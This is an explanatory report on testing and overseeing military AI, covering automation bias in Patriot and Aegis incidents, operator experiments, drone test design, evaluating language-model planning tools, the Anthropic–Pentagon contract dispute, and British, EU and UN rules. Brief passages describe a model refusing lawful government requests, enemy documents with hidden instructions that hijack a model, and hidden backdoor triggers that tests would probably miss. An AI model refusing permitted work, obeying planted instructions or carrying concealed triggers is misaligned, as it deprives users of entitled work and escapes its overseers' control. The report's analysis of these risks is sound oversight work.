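*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for ships. With either system, the crew can identify every radar track by hand, let the system identify threats but do the firing themselves, or let the system fire unless a person stops it.

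The Army and Navy used these similar modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training favoured rote drills over judgement. The Navy involves several qualified sailors in identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

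Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army's choices encouraged automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Requiring human approval did not help because that person had learned to trust the system.

The Navy's approach can fail in the opposite way. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

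Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion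 in the carrier group, and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and said that nobody suffered major injuries.

These cases are good evidence that doctrine and training affect how people use similar automation, but weak evidence that either service's approach is safer overall, because the services face different threats and a handful of accidents cannot establish an error rate. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines both Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot incidents, offers a different explanation, that military users and software developers had too little contact. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists knew that the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. They had written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer that long without restarting it. Testing with ordinary crews should help under either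 explanation, provided developers learn how the crews use the system.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that crews can trust automation too much or too little, but experiments are better at measuring how often they do. The largest experiment on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

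Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more, with some features hidden and either ten or seven seconds for each. In most trials, they then received a recommendation that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong.

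Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator worse at supervising it. But the participants were members of the public looking at still pictures, with no weapon, commander or enemy involved. Horowitz and Kahn argued there was no reason to expect people who do such work to perform differently.

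A later experiment cast doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). The trial totals include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the young public group changed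 theirs about as often either way.

Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. These figures may be misleading. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but 236 cadets would have had only about 520 easy trials with AI advice in total, so the 516 trials counted seem to include many in which the advice and the first answer agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

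The results are encouraging for military education, but the study does not isolate its effect. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, close to guessing. Cadets are also not experienced crews. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note, the design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. The experiments are a reason to test the army drone's own operators rather than assume that either group's error rate applies to them.

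### Designing a test of the operators

An independent test should use soldiers with standard training and their normal equipment, both at the start and at the end of a long shift. The manufacturer's best demonstrator would probably notice errors that a tired soldier would miss. The test team should plan which errors to insert and when, without telling the crews or the programme office.

The errors in the test have to be rare. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If half the labels in a test were wrong, the crew would soon learn to check everything and would look more vigilant than they would be in service.

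Testing whether crews catch rare errors takes a long time. Crews would have to stop 29 wrong attacks out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that they stop at least nine in ten. If one alert in 50 is wrong, the test needs 1,450 alerts. The army could give 29 crews 50 alerts each, with one error at an unpredictable point, so that no crew is put on guard by an earlier error. At ten alerts an hour, each crew would need a five-hour shift. This is practical in a simulator with the real control station, and a smaller number of flights with inert warheads could check whether crews behave similarly outside it. During those flights, a safety officer would need a separate way of stopping the drone.

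Testers must count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. Suppose three crews each face 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 20 are on the wrong vehicle.

| Crew | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped by mistake | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never aborts | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% |
| Checks each target | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% |
| Always aborts | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2% |

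The crew that never intervenes has the best overall score, even though it provides no oversight. Counting only the wrong attacks stopped would give the top score to the crew that always aborts, which makes the drone useless. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids both mistakes and lets the army decide how many lost attacks it will accept to prevent one wrong strike.

A comparison group would help to explain the errors. If operators who see only the video spot 19 of 20 civilian lorries, but operators who also see the recogniser's labels spot 14, the labels are making them worse at the task. Testers can look for errors of omission by letting the drone drift out of its permitted area without a warning and recording whether anyone notices.

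The Tornado and Gettysburg cases suggest inserting another kind of fault. Testers could switch off a position feed or freeze part of the display, then ask the crew which functions they believe are working. Testers should also cut the radio link before the drone selects a target, during the ten-second wait and during the dive. The operator cannot stop a drone that carries on without a link, so the screen has to immediately show that the link is lost, and the crew has to know what the drone will do next.

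### When supervision protects people

A supervisor can be valuable or nearly useless, depending on the weapon's time budget. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 drones would make about five mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles. With the ten-second wait, operators who stop 74 per cent of these attacks would reduce the number to about one, which is a large improvement but still does not make the weapon safe. Without the wait, the typical operator would be too late and the number would stay close to five.

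More time does not solve the problem if the supervisor has no independent information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, far longer than a machine needs, but nearly everything they knew came from the system that was wrong. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that lighten people's mental load can also encourage them to hand over too much of their judgement. The claim that a supervisor makes a weapon safer is therefore strongest when even a slow operator has enough time, can check the target by some other means, and has practised overruling the system.

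Against a salvo of missiles, those conditions rarely hold, and people the weapon defends could die while it waits for a person to act. The important human judgement then comes earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch on automatic fire and what the system may treat as a threat. Testers can still examine that judgement by asking commanders to predict what the system will do in a given situation and comparing their answers with what it does. But they should not count an abort button as a safeguard if nobody could press it in time.

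The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that testers need to settle these questions early because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is mostly right about video delays and the length of the wait, which are hard to change after the army has bought the drone. It is less true of doctrine and training, which can improve or undermine oversight later. If an understaffed unit gives each operator four drones instead of one, the earlier test results no longer show how well operators supervise the drones, even though the software is the same.

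## Testing general-purpose AI models for military use

The drone's recogniser has one job, so testers can measure how well it and its operator do that job. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, can do many different jobs in response to written requests, known as prompts. The same model might draft a supply request and summarise patrol reports. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without further instructions.

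The Pentagon buys general-purpose AI models from companies that also sell them to the public. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

### What makes these models hard to test

A general-purpose model has no military specification because its maker did not build it for a particular military task. Testers cannot verify it until somebody picks a task and decides what counts as a good answer. In February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Not all involve language models, but each one that does needs its own test.

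Military users keep creating more AI tools to test. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of OpenAI's assistant, lets staff build customised assistants, and an officer who builds one to draft transport requests may be its only tester. The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems does not cover generative AI, so testers have only the general rules to follow.

A general-purpose model's written answers are harder to score than the labels a classifier assigns. A summary of 40 patrol reports can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the one report that mentions refugees, so experts have to decide beforehand which facts it must include. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. If it gets a prompt wrong one time in 20, testers must run that prompt 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error.

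Suppliers usually keep their training data secret, so the army cannot check whether the data included the test questions. The army can write new questions from unpublished exercises, but it still won't know which subjects the training data covered badly.

When a general-purpose model is updated, every military tool that depends on it has to be tested again. If 30 tools depend on one model, and each has 200 test cases that take an expert five minutes to score, every new version requires 500 hours of scoring.

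### Testing the model and testing the tool

Suppose the army builds a planning tool on a model it has bought. The tool searches patrol reports, uses the model to estimate where enemy armour is likely to be, and sends the coordinates to the drone's mission software. It finds the right reports 90 per cent of the time, the model estimates the location correctly from them 95 per cent of the time, and the tool passes on the coordinates correctly 98 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, about 84 per cent of the tool's proposals are right, whereas a test of the model alone would give a figure of 95 per cent.

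| Fault | Test of the model alone | Test of the whole tool |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the latest patrol report | Misses the fault, because testers supply the documents | Finds it, if the test uses the army's real files |
| The model confuses two villages with the same name | Finds it, if the questions include such names | Finds it, but may not show which part failed |
| The tool swaps latitude and longitude | Misses it | Finds it |
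| The enemy plants a document with hidden instructions to the model | Shows how easily such text misleads the model | Shows whether the tool acts on the instructions |
| Officers approve proposals without reading the reports | Misses it | Finds it, if ordinary officers take part |

Testing the model alone is still a cheap way to compare suppliers and rule out bad candidates.

Language models can also fail by refusing a lawful request. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Testers should count such refusals separately from wrong answers.

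### Who tests the models

The same court order, from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes military testing in unusual detail. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline results from models and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

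This account comes from an Anthropic executive, although the government also relied on it in court. It includes no scores, pass marks or numbers of prompts. The testers also differ in independence. A cloud company that is paid to host a model has some interest in its approval, and a contractor that builds a planning tool on the model is not an independent tester of that tool.

Suppliers often publish test results for their commercial models, mainly on general skills and dangerous capabilities, but these results apply only partly to a military version. For example, the commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

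The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use, so it has little managerial independence from the projects it promotes. In January 2025 it announced that more than 200 military clinicians and analysts had tried three language models on medical tasks and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. This is decent evidence that people who know a job can find problems with the models, but the number of findings alone is not enough to calculate an error rate.

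The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. It tested general skills and security, including whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. The hijacking tests are relevant to military planning tools, but the evaluation did not test military planning. The National Security Agency is helping to write the standard test methods that Memorandum 11 calls for, and much of its work on models is probably classified. None of these published results shows how often a language model makes mistakes in a military planning or targeting tool.

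### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its limits but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

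On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March.

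The government's main argument is about who controls the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The think tank AFPI, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier cannot expect to be embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits.

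Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the limits reflected how its models behave and fail. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, which would make "lawful" a weak limit. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

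The government has the stronger case on who should decide how to fight, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier. Whether a model is good enough for a task is a separate question. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. His warning is plausible, since his company knows its model well and had a commercial reason not to say so. But the court's account of the exchange includes no error rates from either side.

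Even if the contract had allowed "any lawful use", the testing and review rules in Directive 3000.09 would still have applied before Claude could control a weapon. But the Pentagon can rewrite that directive by itself, while it needs the supplier's agreement to change a limit in a contract.

### Could tests detect sabotage?

The Pentagon had a different worry about reliability, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model does not change. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic could tamper with a later version before delivering it.

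The California court found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain why its own tests would miss such tampering. But they could well miss it, because a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a hidden trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. Any supplier could plant such a trigger, however, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The danger is therefore a better reason to inspect every supplier's models more closely than to single out one company.

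The assessment also lacked independence, because Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office that job.

### Two rulings and new contracts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under the first, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show a hostile motive.

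The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude. The Pentagon could avoid the risk from new versions by keeping an old one, but the judges replied that it cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also considered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Neither ruling establishes how reliable Claude is at any military task.

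On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, and Morse thought it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

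The surviving designation remains in force. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and set itself a 30 September deadline to end all related activity. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the California court's account, and he may have meant the company's standard terms.

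TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that Google and OpenAI have accepted use for "any lawful government purpose". On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. Both new assistants are accredited to handle sensitive unclassified data, but this concerns data protection and does not show that their answers are right. In ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, an OpenAI executive says the service combines clear safeguards with "meaningful human judgment", but the article describes no test of either.

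For testers, a change of model supplier is a large update. If an army replaces Claude with another model in a planning tool, the tool may still search the same files and use the same maps, but the army has to test the tool's proposals again.

### Voluntary tests before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate kind of government testing. According to MeriTalk, it asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models count as advanced. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the aim as finding and repairing flaws before the public release. One concern behind the order was that Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is very good at finding weaknesses in computer code that hackers could exploit.

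Testing a model before release can show that it is dangerous if misused, but not whether it is useful to the army. A model that finds no exploitable flaws in software might still misread patrol reports. Testers at that stage also lack access to the army's finished planning tool, files and officers, and the version the Pentagon later installs may have different safeguards. The army would therefore need its own tests even if every company volunteered its models for testing before release.

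Both kinds of testing need contained ranges, because misconfigured outside evaluations in 2026 let models reach real organisations' systems.

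## Outside assessment in Britain and other states, and legal reviews of weapons

In Britain, outside checks on a defence programme come from ministry policy, safety standards written into contracts, a military safety regulator and lawyers who review new weapons. Britain has no equivalent of the US law that requires a major weapon to complete an operational test before full production, and no test director who reports to Parliament.

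### British approval of military AI

The main British policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, whereas the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI leaves out the last two. Some of its provisions are compulsory and others are only recommended. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were in development.

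The risk owner, who is accountable for the risk of using a system, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence for it is good enough. JSP 936 sets no general pass mark. Confidence in the system has to match how much its users rely on it, so the drone's recogniser needs stronger evidence than software that sorts spare parts.

Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who must approve the project.

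| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or Moderate | The service or other major organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or Critical | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

The rating reflects the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A project team that assumes operators will stop most wrong attacks could therefore give the drone a lower rating than a team that has timed the operators and found them too slow, and would then need approval from someone less senior. The assessment toolkit, in Part 2 of *JSP 936*, does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how a team should reach its rating.

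Under the policy, AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", such as explosions, merits special attention. Projects must go to the ministry's AI policy unit if their ethical risk is high enough to need a decision at the top of the department. It is unclear from the wording whether every AI-enabled weapon must go to the unit or only the riskiest.

Every major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects are properly assured. All have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal. Their executive boards must send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. But the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and JSP 936 recommends but does not require an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects.

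The policy's rules on testing are firmer. It calls for a separate team to verify a model using the team's own data, which should include cases at and beyond the edge of the operating envelope. After retraining, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, and the system's users must take part. If the drone's maker retrained the recogniser every month, the army would have to involve soldiers in testing each time. The US manual lets each programme define what will trigger a new evaluation.

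JSP 936 also requires the ministry to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until officials at the right level have reviewed it. If the uncertainty about a system is too great for its intended use, the ministry must not adopt AI for that use.

Britain's standard for human oversight is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This is no easier to measure than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a British project has to state where people exercise control in each context of use and re-examine this if the context changes. Moving a drone from an empty desert to a road full of refugees, for example, would clearly count as a change.

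### Safety cases, auditors and the regulator

Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety of the drone as a whole. The UK Ministry of Defence introduced it in 1991 and has since enforced it through contracts, according to Kritzinger, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons. The current issue is *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). A companion standard, 00-055, covers software. JSP 936 notes that it addresses machine learning but may need additions for other kinds of AI.

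Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, every identified risk to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, the quoted phrase broadly means that an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a thermal camera would add £2,000 to the price of each of 1,000 drones, or £2 million in total. The army expects the fleet to make five mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles, each killing two people. The camera would prevent three of these attacks, saving six lives at about £333,000 each. British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the army would struggle to call the camera's cost disproportionate, assuming it applied that cost test to civilians in a war zone. But someone would first have to run tests to measure how many attacks the camera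 would prevent.

An independent safety auditor examines the argument that the system is safe and the evidence for it, but has only an advisory role. In a paper published by the safety consultancy Adelard, Froome traces the role to the first, interim version of the standard. For the drone, a good auditor would ask to see the dusk pictures and the failed trials as well as the summary.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016) covers how to select auditors, define their work at each phase of a project, write their contracts and assess what they produce. An auditor hired by the project team is independent of the manufacturer but depends financially on the team. The ministry's general audit rules, *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026), list independence as a principle but require auditors to be independent of the activity they audit only where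 possible.

The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has more power. The government created it in 2010, after the official review of the Nimrod disaster. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority and can withhold approval from an aircraft that breaks its rules. One of those rules, RA1205, covers safety cases for air systems. The drone's safety case would have to comply with it if the drone counts as an aircraft and not as a munition.

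### The drone under British and US rules

The table compares who decides the main questions about the version of the drone that picks its own targets.

| Question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan for operational testing adequate? | No equivalent of the test director | The test director, if the drone is on the oversight list |
| Is the remaining safety risk acceptable? | The risk owner, with advice from the safety auditor | The official designated under MIL-STD-882E |
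| Is it safe to fly? | The Military Aviation Authority | The service's airworthiness authority |
| Is this use of autonomy acceptable? | The service, a ministry committee, a senior civil servant or a minister, depending on the rating | Three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding |
| Would international law prohibit it? | Military lawyers advise | Military lawyers advise |

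The US senior review applies to this drone because the drone selects its own targets, however low its makers believe the risk to be. In Britain, the level of approval depends on a rating that the project itself helps to produce, which gives the project more scope to argue for an easier approval. However, JSP 936 also covers the version in which an operator clicks on each target, which is exempt from the US review, so the British approach seems better at catching a recogniser that influences a human decision.

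JSP 936 describes its evidence as giving assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Members of Parliament therefore depend largely on what ministers tell them, while Congress receives the test director's reports directly.

### Australia and NATO

Australia separates assessing a risk from accepting it. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Independent Safety Assurance* states that commanders and managers make risk decisions, and that assurance is a separate activity. Commanders keep their legal duty to ensure safety whether or not the authority has checked their work. This rule is sensible because people may take less care if they think an outside expert has already looked for the danger.

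The Defence Aviation Safety Authority also issues certificates and permits and has enforcement powers, so it could refuse to certify the drone. But it defines aviation safety in terms of risks to the health and safety of personnel from aircraft operations, so it would probably examine the risk of the drone crashing into its launch crew more closely than the risk of it mistaking a bus for a tank.

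NATO does not approve its members' weapons. In 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Its start-up accelerator, DIANA, gives companies access to affiliated test centres across the alliance, but a trial at one of these centres does not authorise anyone to field a weapon.

A NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in late 2024, according to JSP 936. It is unclear whether the board has finished it. A common standard would let allies who buy each other's equipment reuse some of each other's evidence. For now, if Britain bought the drone from an ally, a British Responsible AI Senior Officer would still have to be satisfied that its AI met British policy.

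### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets testing, documentation and oversight requirements for high-risk AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private company that builds a military drone as well as the army that flies it.

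The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the maker sold the same recogniser to a city for monitoring traffic, the Act would apply to that product, with requirements that depended on the use. The maker might then have useful documents on its training data, which the army could ask for, but they would contain little about tanks under camouflage netting.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The Act therefore does not require an outside assessment of a purely military drone, though member states can still impose their own tests.

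### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not.

Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The drone carries an ordinary explosive charge, so the first two questions are fairly easy. The third is much harder because the drone chooses the target. A lawyer reviewing an artillery shell can work from its accuracy and blast radius, but a lawyer reviewing the drone also needs to know what the recogniser will label as a tank.

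A reviewer needs more than the overall accuracy figure, because the number of false flags depends on the traffic. On the busy civilian road in the earlier example, most of the recogniser's flags would be wrong, but in a valley with no civilian traffic it might never flag a civilian vehicle. A reviewer could reasonably approve the drone for the valley and not for the road.

The reviewer therefore needs the error rate for each set of conditions and the number of trials behind it. The reviewer would also benefit from knowing what the drone does outside its operating envelope or without a radio link, and how often ordinary operators stop a wrong attack in time. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

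JSP 936 helps a little by requiring an analysis of which tasks fall to people and which to the machine, partly to support legal reviews. A report by the research institute SIPRI, described in a note on UNODA's page for the 2026 UN expert meetings, looks at how states could use procurement to meet their legal obligations on military AI. During procurement, buyers specify how people will interact with a weapon, and legal reviews take place. If a lawyer first sees a drone after the army has signed the contract, the manufacturer may have no obligation to share its test data.

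States conduct their own legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 creates no international inspector and does not require states to publish their findings. In 2016 Britain's Ministry of Defence said that military lawyers from all three services carried out its reviews at its doctrine centre. These lawyers are not part of the weapon's programme, but they work within the ministry seeking to acquire it. A favourable review does not make every later attack with the weapon lawful, because the commander must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians each time.

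The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974. The Pentagon's directive on the law of war requires legal reviews of weapons the department intends to acquire, and lawyers in each service carry out most of these reviews. The legal review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and also covers weapons exempt from that senior review.

### Does retraining need a new legal review?

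Article 36 does not mention software updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advised in its 2006 guide to these reviews that states should review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. This advice leaves open how large a modification must be to warrant a new review.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), would have states review any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", fearing that states would interpret it too loosely.

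Both positions have problems. Retraining a recogniser nearly always changes some of its labels, so without the qualifier the army might need 12 legal reviews a year for the drone. With the qualifier, the army could decide that nothing significant had changed because the old and new versions had the same overall score, even if they made different errors. The lawyers should certainly be told if the new version mislabels several ambulances that the old one labelled correctly.

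The army could avoid much of this by agreeing with its lawyers in advance on which changes require a fresh review. These could include a new type of target, a new kind of terrain or a higher rate of false flags on civilian vehicles. For other updates, testers could compare the old and new versions picture by picture and send the lawyers a list of the differences. The lawyers would then focus on the changes most likely to matter.

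### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group stated in its 2023 report that countries must ensure legal compliance throughout a weapon's life, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). It then spent three years working on possible elements of an international agreement.

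The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across a weapon's life, and for testing and evaluation so that states understand its capabilities, limitations and expected effects. At that stage the text allowed for "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots urged caution about relying on them, with good reason, since a simulator can match a drone's average success rate and still wrongly predict which vehicles the drone will attack.

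The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

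The group adopted the report by consensus, but Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said that states should choose their own forms of human control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements do not in themselves create new legal obligations. States can therefore support the same sentence about human control while planning to test for very different things.

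The treaty's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that negotiations begin. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Any decision needed the consent of all 128 parties.

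The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible instrument. The expert group can develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement is "still open". For now, no new international rule requires states to test autonomous weapons in a particular way or let outsiders see the results.

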